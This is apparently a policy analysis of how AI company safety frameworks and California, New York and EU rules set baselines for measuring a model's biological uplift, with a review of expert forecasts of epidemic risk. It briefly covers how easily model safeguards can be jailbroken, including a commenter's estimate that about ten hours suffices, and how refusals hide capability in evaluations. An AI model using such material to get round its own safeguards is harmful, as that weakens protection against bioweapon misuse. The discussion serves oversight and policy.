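This is a serious argument for separating measurement from commitments. A fixed baseline is of little use if the people measuring against it have a strong reason to find a small difference. But the separation removes only one source of pressure, since a company that reports a high risk may still face regulation, bad publicity or lost business. Karnofsky acknowledges that the flexibility that lets a company do the right thing also lets it do nothing. He hopes that outsiders will compare the quality of companies' reports and so push the companies to improve them.

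A comment below Karnofsky's post calls the change a meaningful breach of a promise. The commenter says that Anthropic employees stated more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and that they often dismissed people who expected the company to abandon its commitments. The commenter had also argued for some time that Anthropic could not achieve the security it planned for more capable models. Karnofsky wants people to judge revisions on their merits, without a strong presumption against loosening a commitment. This approach is reasonable for a technical standard that turned out badly, but less so for a promise meant to restrain the company when keeping it became burdensome.

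Karnofsky and the commenter also disagree about how much the biological safeguards achieve. Karnofsky considers them a partial success because he believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without the policy. The commenter estimates that about ten hours of effort is enough to defeat the restrictions on any current model, which would barely delay someone serious about building a biological weapon. However, the commenter admits to having thought about the question for only about five hours. If the estimate is right, the safeguards do little to reduce the risk from determined attackers, and a Risk Report that gave them much more credit would understate the absolute risk, whatever baseline Anthropic used to measure the model's capabilities.

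## OpenAI's 2021 baseline and Meta's "uniquely enable" test

Anthropic has changed its baseline several times, but since April 2025 OpenAI has measured help to novices relative to the tools available in 2021. Meta started with nearly the opposite rule in February 2025, when it tied its most serious risk level to whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. This probably means that the catastrophe could not happen without that particular model. A new model that only matches an existing one can therefore count as dangerous under OpenAI's rule but fall below Meta's most serious risk level, because the existing model could enable the same catastrophe.

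### The tools of 2021

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of its policy on severe risks, classifies a model as High in biology if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and OpenAI measures the assistance relative to unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Before releasing a High model, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm.

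ChatGPT and its competitors did not exist in 2021, so OpenAI can't argue that a model stays below High because those chatbots already give the same help. OpenAI uses a similar baseline to decide which dangers to track. One criterion is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that nobody can currently cause it using existing tools without frontier AI. OpenAI gives the tools available in 2021 as an example of existing tools. This treats the world of 2021 as today's world without AI, though other technology has also changed since then.

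The next level, Critical, has no baseline year. A model reaches it if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or if it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention when connected to suitable equipment.

OpenAI relies heavily on proxies because nobody can give a control group the internet as it was in 2021. It sets "indicative thresholds", which are scores on automated tests that suggest a model may have reached a given capability level. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, then weighs the results and can ask for deeper studies, such as laboratory trials. A test score shows that a model has reached the High level only if OpenAI has correctly judged how much a model with that score helps a novice.

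### The models that OpenAI has treated as High

In June 2025, OpenAI expected some successors of o3 to reach High in biology, according to Fortune (2025). The first it treated as High was ChatGPT Agent, in July. OpenAI did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In August, it did the same with the reasoning version of GPT-5 but judged that gpt-oss stayed below High. These High classifications were precautions, like Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4, so they are weaker evidence of uplift than the definition of High suggests.

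A more recent case is GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development that OpenAI released to approved organisations on 30 October 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model, with no additional training. The two models differ in which requests they answer and who may use them. OpenAI classified the release as High in biology, one level below Critical.

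GPT-Rosalind-6 and GPT-6 Astra have identical weights, but they scored differently on an OpenAI test of knowledge relevant to biological risk. GPT-Rosalind-6, the newer model, refused 9.4% of the questions and scored 78.3%, counting refusals as wrong. Astra refused 29.2% and scored 63.3% on the same basis. The 15-point gap therefore doesn't show that the newer model is more capable.

OpenAI also calculates a score that counts refusals as correct, because safety training may hide some of a model's ability. This adjustment raised GPT-Rosalind-6's score from below the indicative threshold of 80% to 85.0%. With it, the model passed the thresholds on three of the four biological evaluations. The treatment of refusals can therefore affect the result as much as the baseline does.

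The case also shows that a fixed threshold doesn't reflect further progress once models are past it. The new model improved on its predecessor, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, from 28.9% to 49.6% on medicinal chemistry, from 16.7% to 37.7% on genomic analysis and from 44.0% to 61.3% on tasks supplied by working scientists. These are OpenAI's own results and measure useful research rather than danger, but the gains are large, and the biological classification remained High. Judging how much the new model added requires the scores as well as the classification.

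### When OpenAI may lower its safeguards

The 2021 baseline determines whether a model is High. However, the same framework lets OpenAI adjust the safeguards it then requires if another developer has acted less carefully. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that another frontier developer has developed or released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It can then adjust its own safeguards in that area of capability, but only if it meets three conditions:

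1. It assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support this claim.

A competitor's release can therefore change what OpenAI has to do about a model's level, but not the level itself. Anthropic's earlier exception worked similarly, though it did not require Anthropic to remain more protective than its competitor.

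The first condition depends on what attackers do when a model refuses to help them. Suppose everyone seeking help with an attack tries OpenAI's model first. Let s be the share whom its safeguards stop, and let q be the share of those people who then get the same help from the unsafeguarded model. The share who get help from one model or the other is

1 − s(1 − q).

If the safeguards stop 90% of people and four-fifths of those turned away switch successfully, 82% get help. Safeguards that stop only 50% would raise this to 90%. If only half of those turned away switched successfully, the same change would raise the share from 55% to 75%. Weakening the safeguards leaves the share who get help unchanged only if everyone turned away switches successfully.

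OpenAI therefore needs to show that an equally capable model exists, and also to know whether attackers would find that model, have the computing power to run it and use it as effectively as OpenAI's.

The third condition sets only a weak minimum when the other developer has no safeguards, because almost any safeguards would be more protective. Any stricter limit must then come mainly from the first condition, and OpenAI does not define a "meaningful" increase numerically. If several companies used the same clause in turn, each could find that its own adjustment added little to a risk that earlier adjustments had already raised.

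Other developers' models can also affect OpenAI's decisions without this clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds. OpenAI does not attach the three conditions to this step, so a high baseline could make weaker safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI announcing an adjustment.

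### What "uniquely enable" implies

Meta starts with catastrophic outcomes and works backwards to threat scenarios, which describe how someone might cause those outcomes. Its original *Frontier AI Framework* had three risk levels. A model was critical if it would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and high if it gave significant uplift without enabling the scenario. Meta would stop developing a critical-risk model if it could not mitigate the risk, would not release a high-risk model, and could release a moderate-risk one.

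The strict reading of the test fails when two models can each do the job. Let E be 1 if attackers can carry out a scenario with a given set of models, and 0 if they can't. Suppose that models A and B are each sufficient, and that the scenario is impossible without AI:

E(no models) = 0, E(A) = 1, E(B) = 1, E(A and B) = 1.

To find out whether A uniquely enables the scenario, Meta would compare a world with both models to a world with only B. The scenario is possible in both worlds, so A does not meet the test, and by the same reasoning neither does B. Yet if neither model existed, there would be no danger. Courts have long faced the same problem when each of two causes was enough to produce an injury.

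OpenAI's rule, like Anthropic's first policy, avoids this result by leaving the other model out of the comparison. A and B are therefore both High if the scenario concerns novices and known threats.

Meta's test also makes a model's risk level depend on when other models are available. If A appears first, it is critical until B arrives, then stops being critical even though A hasn't changed. If B's developer later withdraws B, A becomes critical again. By then Meta may have published A's weights, which it could not recall.

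The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, raised this problem in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, which called the meaning of "uniquely" unclear and asked whether a model would meet the test if another model, or a small group of human experts, could also make the scenario possible. Meta has since defined a uniquely enabling model as "an essential controlling factor" in an outcome. This suggests that A would not meet the test if an attacker could use B instead, since A would then hardly be essential. On a looser reading, "uniquely" compares a model with a world without any AI, and both A and B would be critical.

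The Center for AI Policy also objected that a model could be critical only if it had every capability a scenario required, so help with a single important step would not count. If an attacker combined two models with different strengths, it's possible that neither would be critical. OpenAI's rule can also miss this danger, because each model, tested alone against the tools of 2021, might not add enough risk to count.

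Meta's approach is a reasonable way to decide whether to withhold one model, but a poor way to classify models, because it leads Meta to record no critical model even when two models make a catastrophe possible. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that outcome-based thresholds are an attempt to accommodate capabilities with both harmful and beneficial uses. A good biology model will contain much information that would help an attacker. Restricting it for that reason alone would deprive researchers of a useful tool, and may protect nobody if attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

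### One model under both rules

Suppose a new model, M, is exactly as capable in biology as an existing model, U, which has no safeguards. In this hypothetical example, 5% of novices would succeed at a dangerous task with the tools of 2021, and 20% would succeed with U, M, or both.

| Rule | Relevant comparison | Result for M |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's High threshold | 20% against 5% | High, if a gain of 15 points is meaningful |
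| OpenAI's clause on other developers | Overall risk before and after weakening M's safeguards | Still High, with weaker safeguards possible |
| Meta's critical level in 2025 | The world with M and U against the world with U alone | Not critical |
| Meta's high level since 2026 | Whether M is a material factor in the outcome | Probably high, depending on the evidence |

Meta might not even have applied its 2025 framework to M, because that version covered only models more capable than the most advanced existing ones. One company after another could have released a model that matched the leading one, and such a rule would have covered none of them.

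Under OpenAI's policy, M would need the safeguards required for a High model unless OpenAI could confirm that U lacked safeguards and meet all three conditions. If U's developer later added good safeguards, the third condition would require OpenAI to strengthen M's again so they remained more protective than U's.

### Meta's revision of April 2026

In April 2026, Meta replaced its original framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, whose main standard is whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. Meta defines this as being a material factor in the outcome. If an attacker used M, M would be a material factor even if the attacker could have used U instead, so the new standard largely solves the problem of two sufficient models.

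Meta kept the "uniquely enable" test in one part of the critical level. A model is now critical if continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a scenario, or if deploying it could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate that risk in the planned deployment. M would still not meet the second condition because U exists, but it could be critical under the first, or high because its deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario.

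Meta's definition of an uplift study may undo some of this improvement. The control group has access to textbooks, the internet and "existing AI models". With this post-AI baseline, a trial of M would be expected to find no uplift if the control group could use U. Someone at Meta relying on that result might conclude that M did not substantially contribute.

But Meta also compares models' performance with human experts' where possible, and those comparisons don't become easier to pass when a competitor releases a better model. M's level would therefore depend on how much weight Meta gave each kind of evidence.

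Meta uses a cumulative baseline elsewhere in the same document. Like OpenAI, it considers only "net new" outcomes, which it defines as those that nobody can currently achieve with existing tools other than general-purpose AI. Meta therefore leaves AI out of the baseline when it chooses which catastrophes to consider, but includes AI when it runs a trial to test whether a model contributes to them.

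In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta called the new framework significantly more rigorous. It is broader, since a model can now reach the high or critical level without being the only one that would enable an attack. It also covers any model trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, even one that does not exceed its competitors. But Meta made the consequences milder, changing the response to a critical model from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" and the response to a high one from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

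The mitigations must bring the risk down to the moderate level or lower, regardless of how strong competitors' safeguards are. As an illustration for biology, Meta would require a model to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER's test of dangerous requests, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical methods of getting around its safeguards. A fixed requirement is not necessarily strict, however, since a model could meet the 40% threshold while giving unsafe answers to as many as 60% of the requests.

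### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon

The frameworks that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon published in February 2025 fall between OpenAI's rule and Meta's original one. The table paraphrases how each company described the danger.

| Company | Help that counts | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Significant assistance to an attacker with few resources, which substantially increases the ability to cause mass casualties | None named in the threshold |
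| Amazon | Expert-level instruction that lets a non-expert reliably produce and use a weapon | Publicly available research and tools, such as internet search |
| Microsoft | Significant uplift to someone trying to develop and use a weapon | Currently available tools and information, including open-weight models |

Microsoft's baseline is the most clearly marginal of the three. If U were an open-weight model, Microsoft could find that M added nothing, although this comparison was only one part of its assessment. Amazon's result would depend on whether it counted U as a publicly available tool. Google DeepMind's threshold mentions an increase but not the starting point, so M could fall above or below it.

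The three companies described roughly the same danger, but a small difference in wording can determine whether a model needs stronger safeguards. In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* called the choice of baseline an open question that might benefit from common industry practices.

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, after Astra had approached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said its models were approaching or crossing thresholds it first outlined in a document dating largely from 2023.

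On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing framework and linked to its April 2025 update. OpenAI still used the levels High and Critical when it classified GPT-Rosalind-6 at the end of October.

The rewrite could change the baseline for biology, but the 2021 baseline also appears in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations. This framework has three tiers of risk. The definition of Tier 2 repeats the High threshold for biology, including the comparison with the tools of 2021. Tier 1 covers models with minimal advantage over "publicly available information or search engines", with no year given. As search engines incorporate better AI, a model could fit Tier 1 because it has little advantage over them, and also fit Tier 2 because it gives novices enough help relative to the tools of 2021.

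## Baselines written into law in California, New York and the European Union

A company can revise the baseline in its own policy, as Anthropic and Meta have done, but it can't revise one set by statute. California and New York both define catastrophic risk in a way that excludes other general-purpose AI models from the comparison. The European Union's code of practice has no single baseline. It lets a company skip some of the code's obligations if a new model is about as safe as an earlier one, or less capable than an open-weight one.

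### The exclusion in California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the largest models to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. For biological risk, the incident must involve the model giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a weapon.

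As enacted, *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) excludes from its definition risks from information that is also public "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". Information in a textbook or on a website can therefore qualify for the exclusion, but information available elsewhere only from another company's chatbot or an open-weight model cannot.

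Because of the qualifier about foundation models, developers cannot ignore dangers that open-weight models already pose under the statute. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a summary by the law firm Goodwin, omits the qualifier and mentions only an exclusion for publicly accessible information, so its readers might conclude the opposite.

New York's RAISE Act has the same exclusion, word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives the same wording. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), replaced the act's main provisions with ones that take effect on 1 January 2027.

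California and New York use nearly the same cumulative baseline as Anthropic's first policy, so a developer cannot excuse its model by pointing to a competitor's equally helpful one. Because the laws name no year, they do not hold a developer responsible for information that has become public since 2021 for reasons unrelated to AI.

### What the exclusion leaves open

New York's baseline excludes the output of foundation models, which the law defines as models trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. The definition has no minimum size, so even a small chatbot's output is excluded. A specialised biological model, such as one trained only on protein sequences, might not meet the definition, in which case its output could count towards the baseline and excuse a developer.

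AI output can also enter the baseline through the web. If someone posts a chatbot's answer on a public website, the website is arguably a source other than a foundation model, even though a foundation model wrote the text. On that reading, the baseline will gradually include more of what AI has contributed as more AI-written material appears online.

New York's act does not define "substantially similar form", so it is unclear how the exclusion applies when a model combines public facts. Suppose a model draws on ten published papers to give a novice one clear answer, and no public source contains all the same facts. The risk counts if the whole answer is compared with public sources, but it is excluded if each fact is compared separately, even though the novice might never have managed to find and combine the papers.

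The exclusion also concerns information, whereas an uplift trial measures everything a model does for people, including correcting their mistakes and saving them time. A trial with an internet-only control group is still fairly good evidence under these laws, because that group uses no AI models. If the control group can use existing AI models, as Meta's current framework describes, the trial would not show how much a model adds to the non-AI sources the laws refer to.

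A developer might still argue that its model did not "materially contribute" to an attack because the attacker could have used another model. That reading would leave the words about foundation models with little effect. Legislators considered which alternative sources should excuse a developer and left foundation models out. A court would probably give that choice some weight, though the developer's argument might be stronger if the attacker had actually used both models.

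### What follows from a catastrophic risk

Neither state's law prohibits releasing a model solely because it poses a catastrophic risk. New York's main requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

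The definition also affects reporting, because harm from a catastrophic risk is a critical safety incident, which a developer must report within 72 hours. Harm would not count if it came only from information that a textbook also contained, but it could count if the only similar source was another chatbot.

However, New York lets each company define the thresholds in its framework. A company could base a threshold on how much its model adds to existing open-weight models, as Microsoft's 2025 framework partly did. This seems to conflict with the statute. The thresholds are supposed to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and under the definition of that risk, a developer cannot use other foundation models as an excuse. But the act does not expressly require the thresholds to use the same baseline as the definition. A company could therefore disclose a threshold measured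 against existing models and follow it, and the attorney general would have to argue that the threshold itself was inadequate.

Because of the compute limit, a developer that trains a capable model with less than 10²⁶ operations has none of these duties, yet other developers still can't count its model as an alternative source. This is reasonable for a cumulative baseline, but it means the laws can leave no one responsible for assessing some of AI's contribution.

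### The earlier Californian bill

The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have given the baseline more serious consequences by prohibiting developers from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. According to Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, the bill covered models that took at least $100 million of computing power to train, and critical harms included mass casualties and incidents causing at least $500 million in damage.

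SB 1047 also had an exception for public information, but defined it differently. As quoted in *My takes on SB 1047*, the exception applied if an ordinary person could reasonably get the information "from sources other than a covered model or covered model derivative". A model that cost $20 million to train was not a covered model. If it was also not derived from one, the developer of a larger model could have used the exception for information that people could reasonably get from the smaller model.

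That baseline would have risen as cheap models improved. Suppose a $100 million model gives dangerous help that no cheaper model can match, and two years later a $20 million model gives the same help. The developer of the next $100 million model could then have claimed the exception, if ordinary people could reasonably get the information from the cheaper one. SB 53 prevents this by excluding all foundation models from the baseline.

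SB 1047 was stricter in another respect, because public information excused a developer only if it was reasonably accessible to an ordinary person. Information in an obscure technical paper might not have met that test. SB 53 requires only that the information be publicly accessible in a similar form. This difference could matter for biology, where a model may help a novice mainly by finding and explaining papers written for specialists.

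### The European code and "similarly safe" models

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. A company can show that it meets them by signing a voluntary code, published in July 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

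That chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), requires companies to decide whether each model's risks are acceptable. They must always assess biological risk, using tiers based mainly on what the model can do. The code describes the danger partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers, but it does not specify what those barriers would be without the model. Williams and colleagues find it unclear whether companies may compare themselves with competitors when choosing safety measures.

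The code does allow one kind of comparison explicitly. A company can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to a particular risk, such as biological attack. The reference model must meet three conditions:

1. It either went on the market before the code's publication or has been through the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the EU's AI Office.
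2. The company knows enough about it. The code presumes this for the company's own models and for any model whose weights and other necessary information the company has.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three conditions. The company must not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause harm. The model's scores on relevant quick benchmarks must all be no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error. The company must also know of no difference between the models, including in their safeguards, that is likely to increase the risk materially. It must allow a wide enough safety margin for uncertainty in these judgements, but it may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.

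If the model qualifies, the company can skip:

- independent outside evaluations of that risk before release;
- free access for outside evaluators after release to study that risk;
- updates to the model's report every six months, provided the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified;
- publication of a summary of the report.

The company must still assess the risk itself, use appropriate safeguards, report serious incidents and justify the comparison in a report to the AI Office. The provision therefore reduces outside scrutiny more than it reduces the company's own work. This is a loss for the assessment of biological risk, as outside reviewers' contribution to OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss showed.

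In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, the speaker calls the clause "pretty broad ranging" and gives the example of a company that releases Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together, which might assess Opus, the largest, and apply similar safeguards to the smaller models. This seems a sensible use of the clause, since repeating every outside test on a weaker model would probably reveal little. The clause causes difficulty when a company uses it for a series of models that slowly become more capable.

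### Whether a chain of comparisons can drift

Suppose outside evaluators test model A, and the company then shows that model B is similarly safe. B goes through the rest of the assessment, and the company sends a report on B to the AI Office. B now appears to meet the conditions for a reference model, so the company could compare model C with B instead of A. The code does not expressly prohibit this.

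If each comparison tolerates an increase of up to d points, the nth model after A can score

n × d

points higher than A. With a tolerance of 2 points, the fifth model could be 10 points above the last one that outsiders tested. The code gives no number for a minor increase, so the figure of 2 is only an illustration.

Several provisions would slow this down. The new model must pass on every relevant benchmark, not just on average. GPT-5.6 Sol gained little on one biology test and much more on another, and a company would have trouble calling the larger gain minor.

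The company must also decide each time whether the new model's risks are acceptable in themselves. If the fifth model had reached a tier that called for stronger safeguards, the company would still need them, however similar the model was to the fourth. This check guards against a large cumulative risk, which the comparison alone does not. But it depends on the company's own tests, and the outside evaluators who might have found an error would not have tested any of the five models.

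A reference model can lose its status, for instance because new evidence shows that its risks are unacceptable. The company then has six months to find another reference for the model that depended on it, or to complete everything it had skipped. Correcting a chain of models could take longer. If A loses its status, the company has six months to deal with B, and if B loses its status only at the end of that period, the company has another six months to deal with C. The code does not set a single deadline for the whole chain, though a careful company would review B and C immediately, since a problem with A is a reason to doubt every model judged similar to it.

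Requiring developers to compare each new model with the last one that outsiders evaluated would prevent most of this drift. Anthropic's earlier rule similarly measured fourfold increases from the last full assessment. Developers could still save effort on weaker or nearly identical models, but small gains would add up until they triggered another outside evaluation.

### Security and open-weight models

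The code uses a different baseline for protecting a model's weights from theft. A company is exempt from the security requirements if its model's capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. A thief would gain little from stealing a model worse than one already available for free.

The exemption rests on a marginal argument, a fairly strong one here, because stealing the weights mainly gives the thief what an open release gives everybody. It applies even if releasing the open model was unwise or its developer never signed the code. One careless release can therefore lift the security requirements for every weaker model, though not the requirement to have appropriate safety measures.

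The exemption will also apply to more models as open-weight models improve. If open-weight models continued to lag by six months on Epoch AI's stricter measure, a new frontier model might need these protections for only about half a year before an open model surpassed it.

Whether a model is exempt can depend on which capabilities the company compares. An open model might be better than the company's model overall but worse at biology. If the company compared only general ability, it could leave its model unprotected, even though stealing it would give a thief biological help that the open model does not. The code's emphasis on reducing systemic risk favours comparing dangerous capabilities too, but the exemption does not say how.

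### One model under each rule

The earlier example of the equally capable models M and U also works here if U is an open-weight model and the 5% of novices who succeed without either model use today's best non-AI sources instead of the tools of 2021. The new model, M, still adds 15 percentage points over those sources and nothing over U. M is assumed to be large enough for each set of rules to apply.

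| Rule | Does U's existence help M's developer? | Result for M |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 in California | No, because U is a foundation model | The risk counts if M meets the rest of the definition |
| The RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No, for the same reason | The same as in California |
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Possibly, if U was not a covered model or derived from one | The resulting harm might not have counted |
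| EU code, outside evaluations | Only if U qualifies as a safe reference model | The company still assesses M, but might skip outside tests |
| EU code, security | Not if M's capabilities equal U's | The company must protect M's weights |

Under the two state laws, the remaining questions are whether M gives expert-level assistance and whether it could materially contribute to an attack on the required scale. A 15-point gain would be evidence of both but would not prove either, because completing an attack takes more than success at one task.

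In the European Union, U is unlikely to qualify as a safe reference model if it gives dangerous help and has no effective safeguards, because that would be a reasonable ground for believing its risks are unacceptable. If U's help turned out to be harmless in practice, the company might be able to use U as a reference, provided it knew enough about how U was made.

A very small difference in capability could decide whether M needs security protection. M would be exempt if it were slightly less capable than U, but not if it were exactly equal, because it would then not be "inferior". Test scores are too uncertain to establish such a small difference, and the code sets no margin for it.

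### Who can settle the open questions

In California, the attorney general enforces SB 53, and the Department of Technology advises the legislature on refining the law's scope, according to the bill analysis *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to issue regulations, which could clarify what counts as a substantially similar form or which baseline a company's thresholds should use.

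Signatories to the EU's code of practice have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply it consistently. The European Commission's page about the code does not explain how to handle chains of reference models or how to decide whether a model is inferior to an open one.

These rules also don't give regulators a figure for AI's total contribution to biological risk. From 2028, New York's office will publish yearly totals of the incidents it has reviewed, but these will cover harm and near-disasters, not the risk of an attack that hasn't happened. The EU's AI Office will receive risk estimates from many companies, but the code allows purely qualitative estimates, such as "moderate" or "critical", which can't be added together.

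## Forecasts of epidemic risk with and without AI

Estimating AI's total contribution to biological risk requires judging how often people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed. There are hardly any data on either, so the best substitute so far is the opinion of subject experts or people with a good forecasting record.

### A fivefold rise

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) is the clearest attempt to quantify AI's total contribution to biological risk. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, invited for their strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. According to TIME, the survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025.

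Respondents estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then gave a new estimate for each of thirteen scenarios in which AI had reached a particular level of ability by early 2026. In one of these, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI matched the top team. Some of the other abilities raised the estimate by a similar amount. If these rates lasted for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher one. The superforecasters gave similar answers, although Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament, before ChatGPT, had generally predicted lower catastrophic risks from biology than experts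 did.

In another scenario, AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, and the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. It is odd that this is lower than the 1.5% for a high test score, because a test score is only indirect evidence that a model helps people in practice, whereas the influenza scenario assumes that it does. With 46 experts, the difference may be noise, but the answers suggest that respondents expected a high-scoring model to help a great deal in practice.

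### What the 0.3% includes

It is tempting to read 0.3% as the risk in a world without AI, but it was the respondents' overall forecast for 2028. It covers the models that existed in early 2025, whatever progress respondents expected by 2028, and some chance that AI would match the virologists. Let p be a respondent's probability that AI does so by early 2026, and let x be the risk if it doesn't. For someone whose answers equal the medians,

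0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × x.

If respondents gave AI a 5% chance of matching the virologists, their forecasts imply a risk of about 0.24% without a match, and a match multiplies that risk by about six. If they gave it a 10% chance, the risk without a match is about 0.17% and the multiple is nine. A chance above 20% would contradict their other forecasts, because it would make the risk without a match negative. Most respondents expected AI to reach this level only after 2030, which suggests that they thought the chance was small.

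Even x describes a world with some AI. The risk without AI cannot be less than zero, so unless earlier AI had reduced the risk, the medians imply a cumulative contribution of 1.2 to 1.5 percentage points at this level of ability. The ratio of the risk with AI to the risk without it is much less certain than the difference, and could be anything from five upwards.

The forecast event may also include accidents. In a later survey, the institute counted accidental releases, such as laboratory leaks, as human-caused. If the same is true here, and accidents make up a third of the 0.3% and aren't affected by AI, then the risk of a deliberate epidemic rises sevenfold, from 0.2% to 1.4%. But AI could make accidents more likely if it encourages inexperienced people to work with viruses.

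### After a model matched the virologists

The Forecasting Research Institute then worked with SecureBio to compare OpenAI's o3 with the teams of virologists, and found that o3 matched the best team. AI had thus reached a level by April 2025 that most respondents had expected only after 2030. The institute thought AI had probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats. TIME's headline about the study was that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely.

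This conclusion needs an extra assumption. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a known flaw in conditional forecasts. People usually ask for them to learn what an event would cause, but the forecasts also reflect whatever else is likely to be true if the event happens. An expert who expected slow progress might have imagined that if AI matched the virologists by 2026, it would also have advanced quickly in other areas, such as designing organisms or automating laboratories. The 1.5% would then include the danger from those advances. This matters less for a cumulative account, because those advances would also be part of AI's contribution, but they may not have happened.

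An expert who learned that o3 had matched the top team so early might also conclude that the test was easier than it looked and that a high score implies less than they had thought.

In a second survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. They also asked for the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, this time including outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The survey began no earlier than August 2025, when o3 had already matched the virologists, yet the median forecast was still 0.3%. If these respondents had known about o3's score and agreed with the earlier experts about what it meant, they should have answered about 1.5%. Perhaps many of them hadn't heard about the score or thought it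 mattered less. The two groups may also have differed in other ways.

Respondents differed widely around the median. A quarter gave 0.005% or less, and another quarter gave 1% or more, at least 200 times as high.

Three months later, Parry and colleagues told respondents that the trial had found no significant benefit from AI, and 65 of the 77 answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's results best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

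Ten of those 15 were superforecasters. The superforecasters had predicted that 8% of novices would complete the central tasks without AI and 16% with it, while the virologists had predicted 30% and 40%. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Both groups of forecasters were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, but laboratory experience doesn't seem to have helped. This is a mild reason to give more weight to the lower forecasts, though skill at predicting a trial may not extend to predicting an epidemic.

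Respondents also forecast the risk under different results from a repeat of the trial with newer models. Their median forecast was 0.3% if 5% of the novices with AI succeeded, 0.7% if 25% of them succeeded and 5% of those without AI did, and 1.3% if half of those with AI succeeded. They expected the true success rate with AI to be 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Interpolating between their answers gives a risk of about 0.4% for a success rate of 11%, far below the 1.5% in the first study.

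The two surveys give similar estimates of epidemic risk if AI gave half of novices real laboratory skills (1.25% and 1.3%), even though the tasks differ. Whether a model with a high test score gives novices those skills remains in dispute. Forecasters underestimated how fast scores would rise and overestimated how much the models of mid-2025 would help in a laboratory. Models have improved since then, so the 0.2% figure may already be too low.

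### An estimate built from its parts

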